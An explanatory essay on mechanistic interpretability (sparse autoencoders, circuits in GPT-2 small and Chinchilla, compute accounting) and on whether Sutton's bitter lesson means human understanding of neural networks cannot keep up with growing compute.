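# Scaling interpretability with compute, and the bitter-lesson objection to human understanding

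## What interpretability is and what it means for it to scale

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI systems. Developers choose a design, data and a training procedure, and the procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts billions of numbers until the network does its task well. The result often works without anyone knowing how. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it, and warns that it may widen as models grow.

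Testing a network's behaviour only partly closes that gap. Two networks can give the same answers to every test question but use different computations, one of which fails on unfamiliar input. Mechanistic interpretability tries to tell such networks apart by explaining their behaviour through the computations that their parameters and activations carry out. Researchers first developed its methods on small networks. People disagree about whether these methods "scale" to the largest networks, partly because they use that word to mean different things.

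### Parameters, activations and training compute

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Once training ends, they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while turning an input into an output, so they change with every word. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads the list and adds its own contribution. Many interpretability tools read or alter this list.

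Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model. For a standard language model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) breaks down the factor of 6. For each token, the forward pass through the network uses about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, uses about four more, for a total of six. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × (2 × 10¹¹) = 1.2 × 10²² operations.

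The estimate is slightly low. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counts the operations component by component for Meta's Llama 2 models and gets 12% more than the formula for the 7-billion-parameter version and 20% more for the 70-billion one. That hardly matters when comparing models that differ a hundredfold. Some newer models use only part of their parameters on each token, so for them N has to count only the active ones, as it does in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Running a trained model needs only the forward pass, about 2N operations per token, and collecting new activations for interpretability takes at least that much.

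### Features, superposition and circuits

A neuron is a single unit in a network, and its activation is one number. The obvious way to read a network, one neuron at a time, mostly fails in practice. For example, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, which leaves no sensible way to label it.

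Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons that the network can add more or less strongly. The property might be "this text is French", "this sentence flatters someone", or something people have no word for. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network reuses consistently but that have no natural human description, and they note that most research has concentrated on concepts people can readily understand.

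The leading explanation for the jumbled neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored extra features by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours. If features seldom occur together, the interference is rare, and a nonlinear step at the output that sets negative numbers to zero can filter out much of what remains; without that step, the network never stored the extra features.

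It is less certain how far this applies to large language models. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in these models a hypothesis, because neurons can also respond to several unrelated things for other reasons.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Features for Dallas being in Texas became active first, and these connected to features for Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This change is evidence that the model used the Texas features to produce its answer, and that they weren't just a by-product.

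*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for finding a circuit. Researchers pick a task and a set of example inputs, and treat the network's components as nodes in a graph. They replace each component's activations in turn with those from a contrasting input, and keep the components whose replacement changes the answer. Then they guess what each remaining component does and test the guess with experiments, usually several times. Finally, they check that the circuit on its own behaves like the whole network on that task.

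### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. To test whether a model represents the language of a text, they collect its activations on French and non-French passages, label them, and see whether a simple classifier can tell them apart. Probes take little compute, but they need labelled examples, so they find only properties that researchers already thought to look for. They also detect only a correlation between the activations and the property. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of image models in which one layer detects snouts, fur and eyes, and a later layer combines them into a dog's head. A probe trained on the earlier layer will detect dogs, although the network has not yet built a dog detector at that layer.

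Steering vectors change a model's activations, whereas probes only read them. In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger (2024) describes the basic method, which is to run angry texts and calm texts through the model, average the activations for each group, and subtract the calm average from the angry one. Adding the difference to the activations during a later run makes the output angrier, and subtracting it makes the output calmer. Geiger also remarks that one can simply ask a model to be angry, and that no one has yet found a setting where steering clearly works better than asking.

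Neither tool produces an inventory of what a network represents. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) aims at one. It is a second, much simpler network that takes in one list of activations from the model under study and puts out a reconstruction of the same list. On the way it has to express the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version roughly as follows, leaving out constant offsets:

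z = ReLU(W_enc x)

x̂ = W_dec z

The input x is a list of d activations. The encoder matrix W_enc turns it into a longer list z with n entries, one for each feature in the dictionary, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec holds the dictionary itself: each of its columns is a direction in the model's activations, and z fixes how much of each direction goes into the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

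L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The sparsity penalty ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, so it falls when fewer features are active. The constant λ sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to the reconstruction error. According to Shu and colleagues, raising λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate.

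The penalty uses the sum of sizes as a substitute for the number of active features. Counting them directly would be ideal, but a count doesn't change when a number moves slightly, so it gives no direction for adjusting the model during training. Penalizing the sum also weakens features that really are present. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a "TopK" SAE, which keeps the k largest entries of z, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone. The number of active features is then fixed in advance.

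Researchers want the dictionary and the record of which entries were active on which inputs. The reconstruction is of little use to them, since they already have the original activations. The entries are unlabeled, so a person or a language model has to look at the texts on which an entry is most active and guess what those texts have in common.

SAEs can also be large. For example, if a hypothetical model's activation list has 5,000 numbers and the dictionary has a million entries, the encoder and decoder have 5 billion parameters each. Together, they have as many parameters as the entire 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, but describe the activations at only one layer.

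### Three meanings of "scales"

In the weakest sense, a method scales if it still runs on larger models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. It studied how the model picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a 7-billion-parameter version did so only 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Existing tools still worked on the large model, and identified 45 components that together accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the correct letter. But the explanation of what those components do was only partial, even for this one narrow skill. Some of them seemed to track "the Nth item in a list", which fitted ordinary questions with options A to D but only partly fitted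 questions with random letters as labels.

In a more demanding sense, interpretability scales only if the human labour per model has a ceiling that does not rise with the model's size. Anthropic's circuit work did not meet this standard in 2025, when researchers needed a few hours to understand a single circuit, even on prompts of only tens of words. Barez and colleagues call manual inspection of features and circuits "impractical" at current model sizes. Sharkey and colleagues report that machines have taken over some steps, including labelling features and searching for the relevant components, but when they wrote, researchers still had to work out what the parts of a circuit do.

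In the most demanding sense, interpretability scales if explanations improve as more compute goes into them, and that compute stays a bounded fraction of the model's training compute. A method can fail on the second condition alone. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) states that its approach is infeasible for fully interpreting frontier models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), however, reports interpretability scores that rise with training compute. For SAEs, Sharkey and colleagues thought it unclear whether the relative amount of compute needed grows or shrinks as models get larger.

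A method can meet one of these standards and fail another, as an example with invented round numbers shows. The method finds features in three models, each with ten times as many parameters and training tokens as the one before. The number of features grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and a person needs six minutes to label each feature. A working year has 2,000 hours.

| Invented model | Training compute | Features found | Human labelling | Compute spent on explaining | Share of training compute |
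|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 100,000 | 5 person-years | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1% |
| 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²² | 1 million | 50 person-years | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 10% |
| 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 10 million | 500 person-years | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

The method scales in the weakest sense, because the software runs on all three models, but the labour is not bounded, since it grows tenfold at every step. If a language model did the labelling and people only spot-checked a fixed sample, the labour would stay at 200 hours per model whatever its size, but the compute for explaining would still grow faster than training compute. Each step multiplies training compute by 100 and the compute for explaining by 1,000, so explaining goes from using 1% as much compute as training to using 100% as much, and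 one more step would take it to 1,000%. In general, if the compute for explaining grows as Cᵃ, where C is training compute, the ratio of the two grows as Cᵃ⁻¹, which stays bounded only if a is at most 1. In the table, a is 1.5.

A method that needs little compute can also fail to scale. Suppose one never uses more than 1% of training compute and accounts for 60% of what each model does, however much of that 1% it uses. Extra compute would not help it explain more. The score used to measure how much a method accounts for can also improve while the explanation gets worse. Gao and colleagues give an extreme example for SAEs, an infinitely large dictionary with a separate entry for every possible list of activations. It would reconstruct each list perfectly with a single active feature but explain nothing.

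The dispute is over whether people or computation should do the work of explaining models. Sutton's bitter lesson is the claim that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Researchers persuaded by it expect any explanation that people must find and read to fall behind as models grow, so they would leave the work to computation. Defenders of human understanding reply that people would then be relying on AI to audit AI. Olah gave this worry as a reason for humans to do the analysis themselves if at all possible.

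## Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In March 2019 he posted a short essay on his website, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), about what 70 years of AI research had taught the field. He concluded that computation had beaten built-in human knowledge "by a large margin". He called the lesson bitter because the methods researchers liked best had lost.

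### The argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. If the amount a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years. He argues that most researchers still work as if the amount were fixed, in which case about the only way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the task. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying. In the long run, the gains level off and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that puts far more computation into search (trying out many possibilities) or learning.

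Cheaper computation alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because both camps can buy it. Suppose hand-built knowledge makes a program as good as a general one that uses 32 times as much computation. If both programs keep improving with computation at the same rate, the general one never catches up, but if the knowledge-based program has stopped improving, its lead disappears after five doublings, or seven and a half years. Sutton's argument therefore depends on knowledge-based programs ceasing to improve. His evidence that they do is mostly historical, but he also argues that building in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it worse at using extra computation. He adds that time spent on one approach takes time from the other, and that researchers become psychologically committed to their approach.

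### Chess, Go, speech and vision

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions. According to Sutton, researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game took this badly. They said that brute force was not a general strategy and that people didn't play chess that way.

Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers had worked hard to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game, and Sutton judges that all this work proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale. Learning mattered more in Go than it had in chess in 1997. The successful programs played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates a player's chance of winning from a given position.

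The speech case comes from a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using statistical methods based on hidden Markov models, which find the most probable words in a recording and need much more computation. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, recalls a joke by the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek that his recognizer got better every time he fired a linguist. Deep learning later improved speech recognition further while relying even less on human knowledge.

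Early computer vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, or used hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. Sutton says the field has discarded all these methods. The neural networks that replaced them keep only a few built-in ideas, chiefly convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image.

Sutton chose these cases to illustrate his thesis and didn't look for counterexamples. The largest case since then is language. According to a 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib, older language systems emphasized linguistic rules and symbolic structure, while OpenAI's GPT-3 and its successors use generic designs and vast amounts of data and computation.

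### The second lesson

Sutton also concludes from this history that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. In his view, these belong to the outside world, whose complexity is endless, so designers should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity. An agent should be able to discover things as people do, and building in people's discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works.

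"The Bitter Lesson" gives advice about what to put into an AI system. It does not discuss how to explain a trained system, so critics who use it against interpretability are extending its argument.

### What kind of claim it is

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*), Sutton called the bitter lesson an empirical observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70. Patel had asked what happens once AI systems can do research themselves. Human researchers are scarce, and their number grows far more slowly than computation. AI researchers would multiply along with the computers they run on, so handcrafted solutions might become a sensible use of computation. Sutton objected that Patel was assuming the hard problem was already solved, but he didn't insist that the lesson would still hold.

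The pattern depends on computation continuing to get cheaper, which Sutton states outright, and on having some measure of success, which the essay takes for granted. Examples of such a measure are whether a chess program wins and whether a speech recognizer gets a word right. Search needs a way to rank the possibilities it tries, and learning needs a signal to improve on. Sutton came close to stating this second condition when he told Patel that without a goal there is no sense of better or worse. One point in dispute is whether explanations of neural networks meet it.

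Sutton wrote that using human knowledge and using more computation "need not run counter to each other", and complained only that in practice they tend to. Many people have read the essay more crudely, for example as saying that researchers should never use human knowledge. His argument is also compatible with specialised systems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson and separates knowledge of a domain from specialisation in it. As computation grows, the builders of a protein-folding system need to know less about proteins, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

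The other crude version is that only scale matters. Rogers calls this the "hard" reading and doubts that many language researchers are committed to it. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient network design, traces the slogan "Scale Is All You Need" to the essay's reception and argues that scale is necessary but not sufficient. Sutton himself said in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast from August 2026, that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. Patel makes a similar point in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, writing that the aim is to find techniques that make the most effective and scalable use of computation, rather than to use as much as possible.

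### Nielsen's objections

The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen accepts much of the essay but thinks it oversimplifies the history. Deep Blue's search evaluated about 200 million positions per second at its peak, but it judged them using about 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file when the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's builders considered this rule critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen therefore counts Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and human knowledge, and he guesses that a program relying on self-play alone would have lost badly to it on 1997 hardware.

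Nielsen accepts that later programs support Sutton. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi, and learned by playing against itself. But AlphaZero came two decades after Deep Blue, and Nielsen complains that Sutton calls general methods "ultimately" best without saying whether that means five years or a hundred. That is little help to someone choosing a method for the next five or ten years. The 32-fold advantage in the earlier example would last seven and a half years if computation doubled every 18 months, and a century if it doubled every 20 years.

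In some fields the advantage may be much larger than 32. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on particle physics problems that are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but workable when researchers build in the physical symmetries. Cranmer suspects that without them, the data and computation needed may grow exponentially. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This seems a better rule than Sutton's blanket advice against building in symmetries. Unlike a chess expert's rule of thumb, which is sometimes wrong, an exact symmetry rules out only wrong answers, so it need not cause a plateau.

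Nielsen's other counterexamples come from outside AI. People write operating systems and calculators as ordinary programs. In factoring whole numbers, better algorithms based on human understanding have brought far more progress than faster chips. Coding agents have since weakened the operating-system example, though they still write ordinary code. The factoring example still holds, but it is only limited evidence against the lesson because better algorithms usually benefit from faster computers too. Nielsen ends up treating the lesson as a heuristic to keep in mind while testing what works.

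### Brooks's objections

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* within about a week of Sutton's post and was much more hostile. He argues that deep learning moves human ingenuity elsewhere without reducing the need for it. People designed convolution so that a network would recognize an object anywhere in the picture, and making the network learn this instead would make training many times more expensive. People also design the architecture and training procedure for each problem and build the datasets. Brooks gives the example of a network that read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human would do that, because people know that stop signs are red. If engineers fix the problem by collecting and labelling more images, he says, they are building in knowledge just as much as if they had programmed the network to handle colour properly.

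Sutton himself had named convolution as one of the few ideas that survived, so he and Brooks agree on the facts but disagree about whether convolution counts against the lesson. A reader of the Econlib essay argues that better general learning algorithms don't refute the lesson. That is true, but if every human idea that scales counts as a "general method", the lesson becomes the claim that methods that scale win at scale. The lesson keeps some content if we ask whether the human contribution has to grow with each new task. Convolution passes that test fairly well, because someone worked it out once and others have used it on all sorts of images. Deep Blue's rook rules fail it because they are useless outside chess. Datasets that experts have to label afresh for each problem also fail, and Brooks's criticism holds for them.

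Brooks also wants a full accounting that includes money, electricity and carbon. He reports that some computer architects see the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to 20. When he wrote, the computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain. Nielsen also expects a slowdown, but thinks specialised chips and other improvements could still yield a millionfold gain in computation per dollar over a few decades. Sutton now shares at least Brooks's complaint about power. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, aims to build an agent that learns continually on about 20 watts.

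### Whether language models follow the lesson

Rogers thinks large language models may be a counterexample to the lesson, though many people cite them as its greatest success. Sutton warns against researchers building their knowledge into systems, but Rogers thinks this leaves a loophole for the human knowledge in training data. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, but people have to write the texts that a language model learns from. In her view, scaling has made the field more dependent on human knowledge while giving researchers less control over it.

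Sutton has moved in a similar direction. He told Patel in 2025 that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would make them the next example of a knowledge-based approach that lost. On the Sequoia Capital podcast in 2026, he called them both a positive and a negative example, because they enabled enormous scaling but rely on the internet, which is finite. He thinks this reliance will eventually hold them back.

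Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience, and pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that people could have started with human knowledge in every case of the bitter lesson, but that in practice this had always turned out badly because they got locked into that approach. He considered mathematics closer to ordinary planning, where the rules are known, than to learning how the physical world behaves.

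Developers can also have models write new training text, which Sutton calls "a big mistake". His co-founder at Oak Lab, Khurram Javed, argues that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good, so human expertise remains the bottleneck. Sutton adds that any program that generates such data will produce a world far smaller than the real one. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix...* (2026) reports a published rebuttal to the related fear that synthetic data degrades models. According to the rebuttal, models degrade when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when developers add it to the human data. This doesn't address Javed's point about who chooses the synthetic data. Javed's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers without a person.

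Trask defends the use of human data in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, arguing that learning everything from scratch would amount to rerunning evolution and that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of computation. Sutton replies that digital agents would have to learn from scratch only once, since each new agent could start as a copy of an experienced one.

Sutton has a commercial stake in the outcome because Oak Lab's success depends on learning from experience. His claim that language models will end up on the losing side of the bitter lesson is also a forecast, whereas his chess and speech examples were already settled when he wrote. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with current technology but might be feasible in five to ten years.

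## The objection that human understanding cannot keep up with compute

Applied to interpretability, Sutton's lesson becomes an argument about labour. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. As computation gets cheaper, developers train larger models.
2. Reverse-engineering a model takes skilled human labour, and a larger model takes more of it.
3. The supply of skilled human attention does not grow, or grows far more slowly than computation.
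4. People can therefore explain a smaller and smaller share of each new model.
5. Money spent on human reverse-engineering would do more good elsewhere.

The argument compares rates of growth, so one impressive explanation of one network doesn't refute it.

The second premise has supporters on the forums where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Thane Ruthenis published an agenda there in September 2025 called *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, which aims at algorithms that would turn data into a world model written in something like readable code. Ruthenis argues for it partly on the grounds that mechanistic interpretability needs more human labour as models get bigger, whereas in this approach general-purpose methods would do everything except the final reading. One critic on the forum used the same reasoning against the agenda, arguing that labour is so scarce compared with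 compute that scaling up uninterpretable models will achieve more until AI can do the research itself. He set aside the risk of human extinction for the sake of the discussion, but that risk is a large part of why people work on interpretability.

### How fast the labour bill grows

The first premise is true, but models grow more slowly than the compute used to train them. In the invented example with three models, each hundredfold increase in training compute came with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much human labelling.

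Whether a developer could afford this depends on whether the extra compute comes from a larger budget or lower prices. If the price of compute stays the same, the training budget grows a hundredfold and the labelling bill only tenfold, so labelling gets cheaper relative to training. If the price falls to a hundredth, the training budget stays flat and the labelling bill still grows tenfold. If the developer spends ten times as much on compute at a tenth of the price, the two bills grow at the same rate. The objection is therefore much stronger when compute grows because prices fall, which was Sutton's starting point, than when it grows because budgets rise.

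Money can't produce trained people at will, though. Human attention does grow, and in 2023 some people, including Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, thought too much of it was going to interpretability. In his forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie reported that 14 of the 16 final projects in one AI safety training programme were on interpretability, and that interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as hackathons on other topics. But keeping up with three tenfold increases in compute would require a thousand times as many researchers, which no training programme can deliver. The third premise holds if it means that attention grows more slowly than compute.

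### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The second premise is harder to judge because few researchers have tried to explain the same kind of behaviour in small and large models. Two well-known studies give some idea of the work involved.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 117 million parameters, picks the last word of a certain kind of sentence. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, whom the model has to name. The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They concentrated on attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one token to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, and the circuit they found uses 26, which they sorted into seven classes. Three classes do most of the work:

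- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and pass on where.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to steer the name mover heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads copy the name they attend to most, which is now "Mary", to the output.

To test the circuit, the researchers switched off every attention head outside it by replacing each head's activations with averages from similar sentences about unrelated people. The full model scored the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one on average, and the circuit alone kept 87% of that margin.

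This figure overstates how much they understood. A simpler circuit that left out two of the seven classes kept a similar share. When the researchers switched off all the name movers, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been doing little took over. A complete circuit should respond to losing heads as the full model does. Their circuit did when they removed heads at random or one class at a time, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's margin and the model's as much as 3.09 points apart.

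The circuit also leaves a lot out. Wang and colleagues did not study the MLPs, the layers of neurons between the attention layers, although the model could no longer do the task when they switched off every MLP except the first. They didn't fully understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Segerie noted that the analysis covers why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" but not why it considers either name, and that explaining the circuit and the method properly would take a three-hour video. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, a larger version, some of the heads with the most influence on the output didn't attend to the two names.

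The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" increased how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. The researchers admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit.

Researchers still use this circuit as a reference point. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies the same task in the same model, partly to compare its findings with the published ones.

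### A circuit in Chinchilla

Chinchilla is about 600 times as large as GPT-2 small and has 5,120 attention heads. Lieberum and colleagues identified 45 components in it, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, and looked most closely at the "correct letter heads", which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Each of these heads picks the letter by comparing a list of numbers at the end of the prompt with a list at each option. They could compress these lists to three dimensions without making the heads perform worse.

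They then changed the prompts to find out what the three dimensions represent. The compressed heads worked about as well as before when the researchers changed the punctuation between the options or removed the introductory sentence. With random capital letters as labels, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which suggests that some of what it captured was specific to A, B, C and D. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

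In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this study as evidence that such work doesn't scale. They say it took months and that the components did worse when the format changed "just slightly". The second point is only half right, since changing the labels made a significant difference but changing the punctuation did not. Lieberum and colleagues do call the manual work "very labor intensive", and they traced only the last part of the circuit in any detail.

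### Whether larger models need more labour

The list of components to explain grew from 26 in GPT-2 small to 45 in Chinchilla, a model about 600 times larger. This is weak evidence, because the tasks differ and the Chinchilla circuit is incomplete, but it suggests that the labour of explaining a single behaviour need not grow in proportion to model size.

But the number of behaviours grows too. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla couldn't match multiple-choice answers to their letters, so it had no working circuit for this to explain. A model that can write software and plan experiments has many more circuits to explain. I would therefore restate the second premise to say that explaining everything a larger model does takes more labour, because it does more things.

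The objection might fail if large models reuse the same parts for many purposes. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. A researcher who understands the feature for "small" in English therefore already knows something about how the model handles French and Chinese. But Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so nobody knows how much of the rest is shared.

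AI systems could also supply the labour, which would undercut the third premise, but it is hard to test whether they can. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 described the GPT-2 circuit by listing the heads that earlier work had reported, so a correct description of the circuit would not prove that GPT-5 could discover one.

### The argument from complexity

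A separate objection, which would apply even if labour were unlimited, is that a network may have no description short enough for a person to hold in mind.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made an early case for this objection in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They compare tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough to never lose, with Go, which needs so many rules that nobody knows the number. Any small set of Go rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better.

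Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to be even harder to compress than ones that play Go, because much of the world consists of peculiarities. People know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, but nobody could derive these facts from a general principle. They therefore recommend studying how networks learn, though they allow that someone may eventually find a way to understand trained networks.

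In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes, into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, developers might not have needed such a complex model. They add that a short explanation leaves out the rare cases for which no simple rule works, and that these are often the dangerous ones.

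Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a version of this objection. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes the same outputs as the model f, and let g be an explanation with K(g) < K(f). If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function and K(g) would equal K(f), which contradicts the assumption. So any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input.

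That result alone doesn't establish how often the explanation is wrong, how much the errors matter, or how large K(f) is. The weights are one way of writing the function down, and possibly a very wasteful one. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate on a limited range of inputs.

*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that most programs can't be compressed into much smaller structures, and considers this particularly relevant to large neural networks. At most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 functions have a description of k bits or fewer, so there are too few short descriptions to cover most programs. But trained networks are far from a random sample of programs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a network can only do well on unseen data by exploiting regularities, which it equates with compressibility.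 A network that generalizes should therefore be more compressible than a random program of the same size, though a person might not be able to read the compressed version.

I think the kilobyte figure is the weakest part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. Engineers can't hold an operating system's source code in mind, but they understand it well enough to read the part they need. An explanation of how a model recalls capital cities also doesn't have to list them.

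Their point about rare cases is much stronger, at least when people want a guarantee. "This model will never deceive its users" is a claim about every input, so an explanation that works for typical inputs can't establish it. Lieberum and colleagues had a small version of this problem when they tried to summarize the correct letter heads in a few lines of pseudocode. They called one variable "item_nums", which suggests that the heads respond to an option's place in the list whatever its label. This is only roughly true, and they thought the difference would probably matter for odd inputs such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D. They concluded that pseudocode might be enough for a coarse description, but that detailed work probably had to use the linear algebra.

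The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts is more optimistic. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a discussion paper written that August for a meeting of interpretability researchers, he answers the complexity argument by comparing AI with biology. He argues that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The comparison is fair with respect to access, because researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat any experiment exactly. But people designed the training procedure, not the computations it produced, and those computations may have no short description even if researchers can record all of them. Biologists also manage without a complete account of any organism, so their success supports partial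 understanding as a goal more than full reverse-engineering.

### Where the money should go instead

Interpretability work could still be worth doing even if people can explain only a shrinking share of each model, because that share might include what matters most. Critics therefore also need to argue that the explanations are of little use or that something else works better.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that almost anything people hoped to do with interpretability could probably be done better without it. He criticized the plan to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones, because a feature for guns may only mean that the model can recognize a gun. He argued that danger comes from how parts combine, much as single atoms tell you little about whether a substance is dangerous. He wanted more people to work on technical questions in AI governance and on benchmarks for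 dangerous capabilities. A commenter objected that designing a safe system requires understanding what goes on inside it. Segerie later wrote that some of his claims had turned out to be wrong and that he had become more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and work on steering models through their representations. He still stood by the priorities he had recommended.

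Hendrycks and Hiscott, writing in AI Frontiers, base their argument on the field's record and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, for example, are meant to highlight the parts of an image that a decision depends on. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values, so the maps can't have been showing much of what the network had learned. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a certain neuron, but the pattern disappeared when they switched to another dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott also count sparse autoencoders among the disappointments. They advise scaling down mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will fail.

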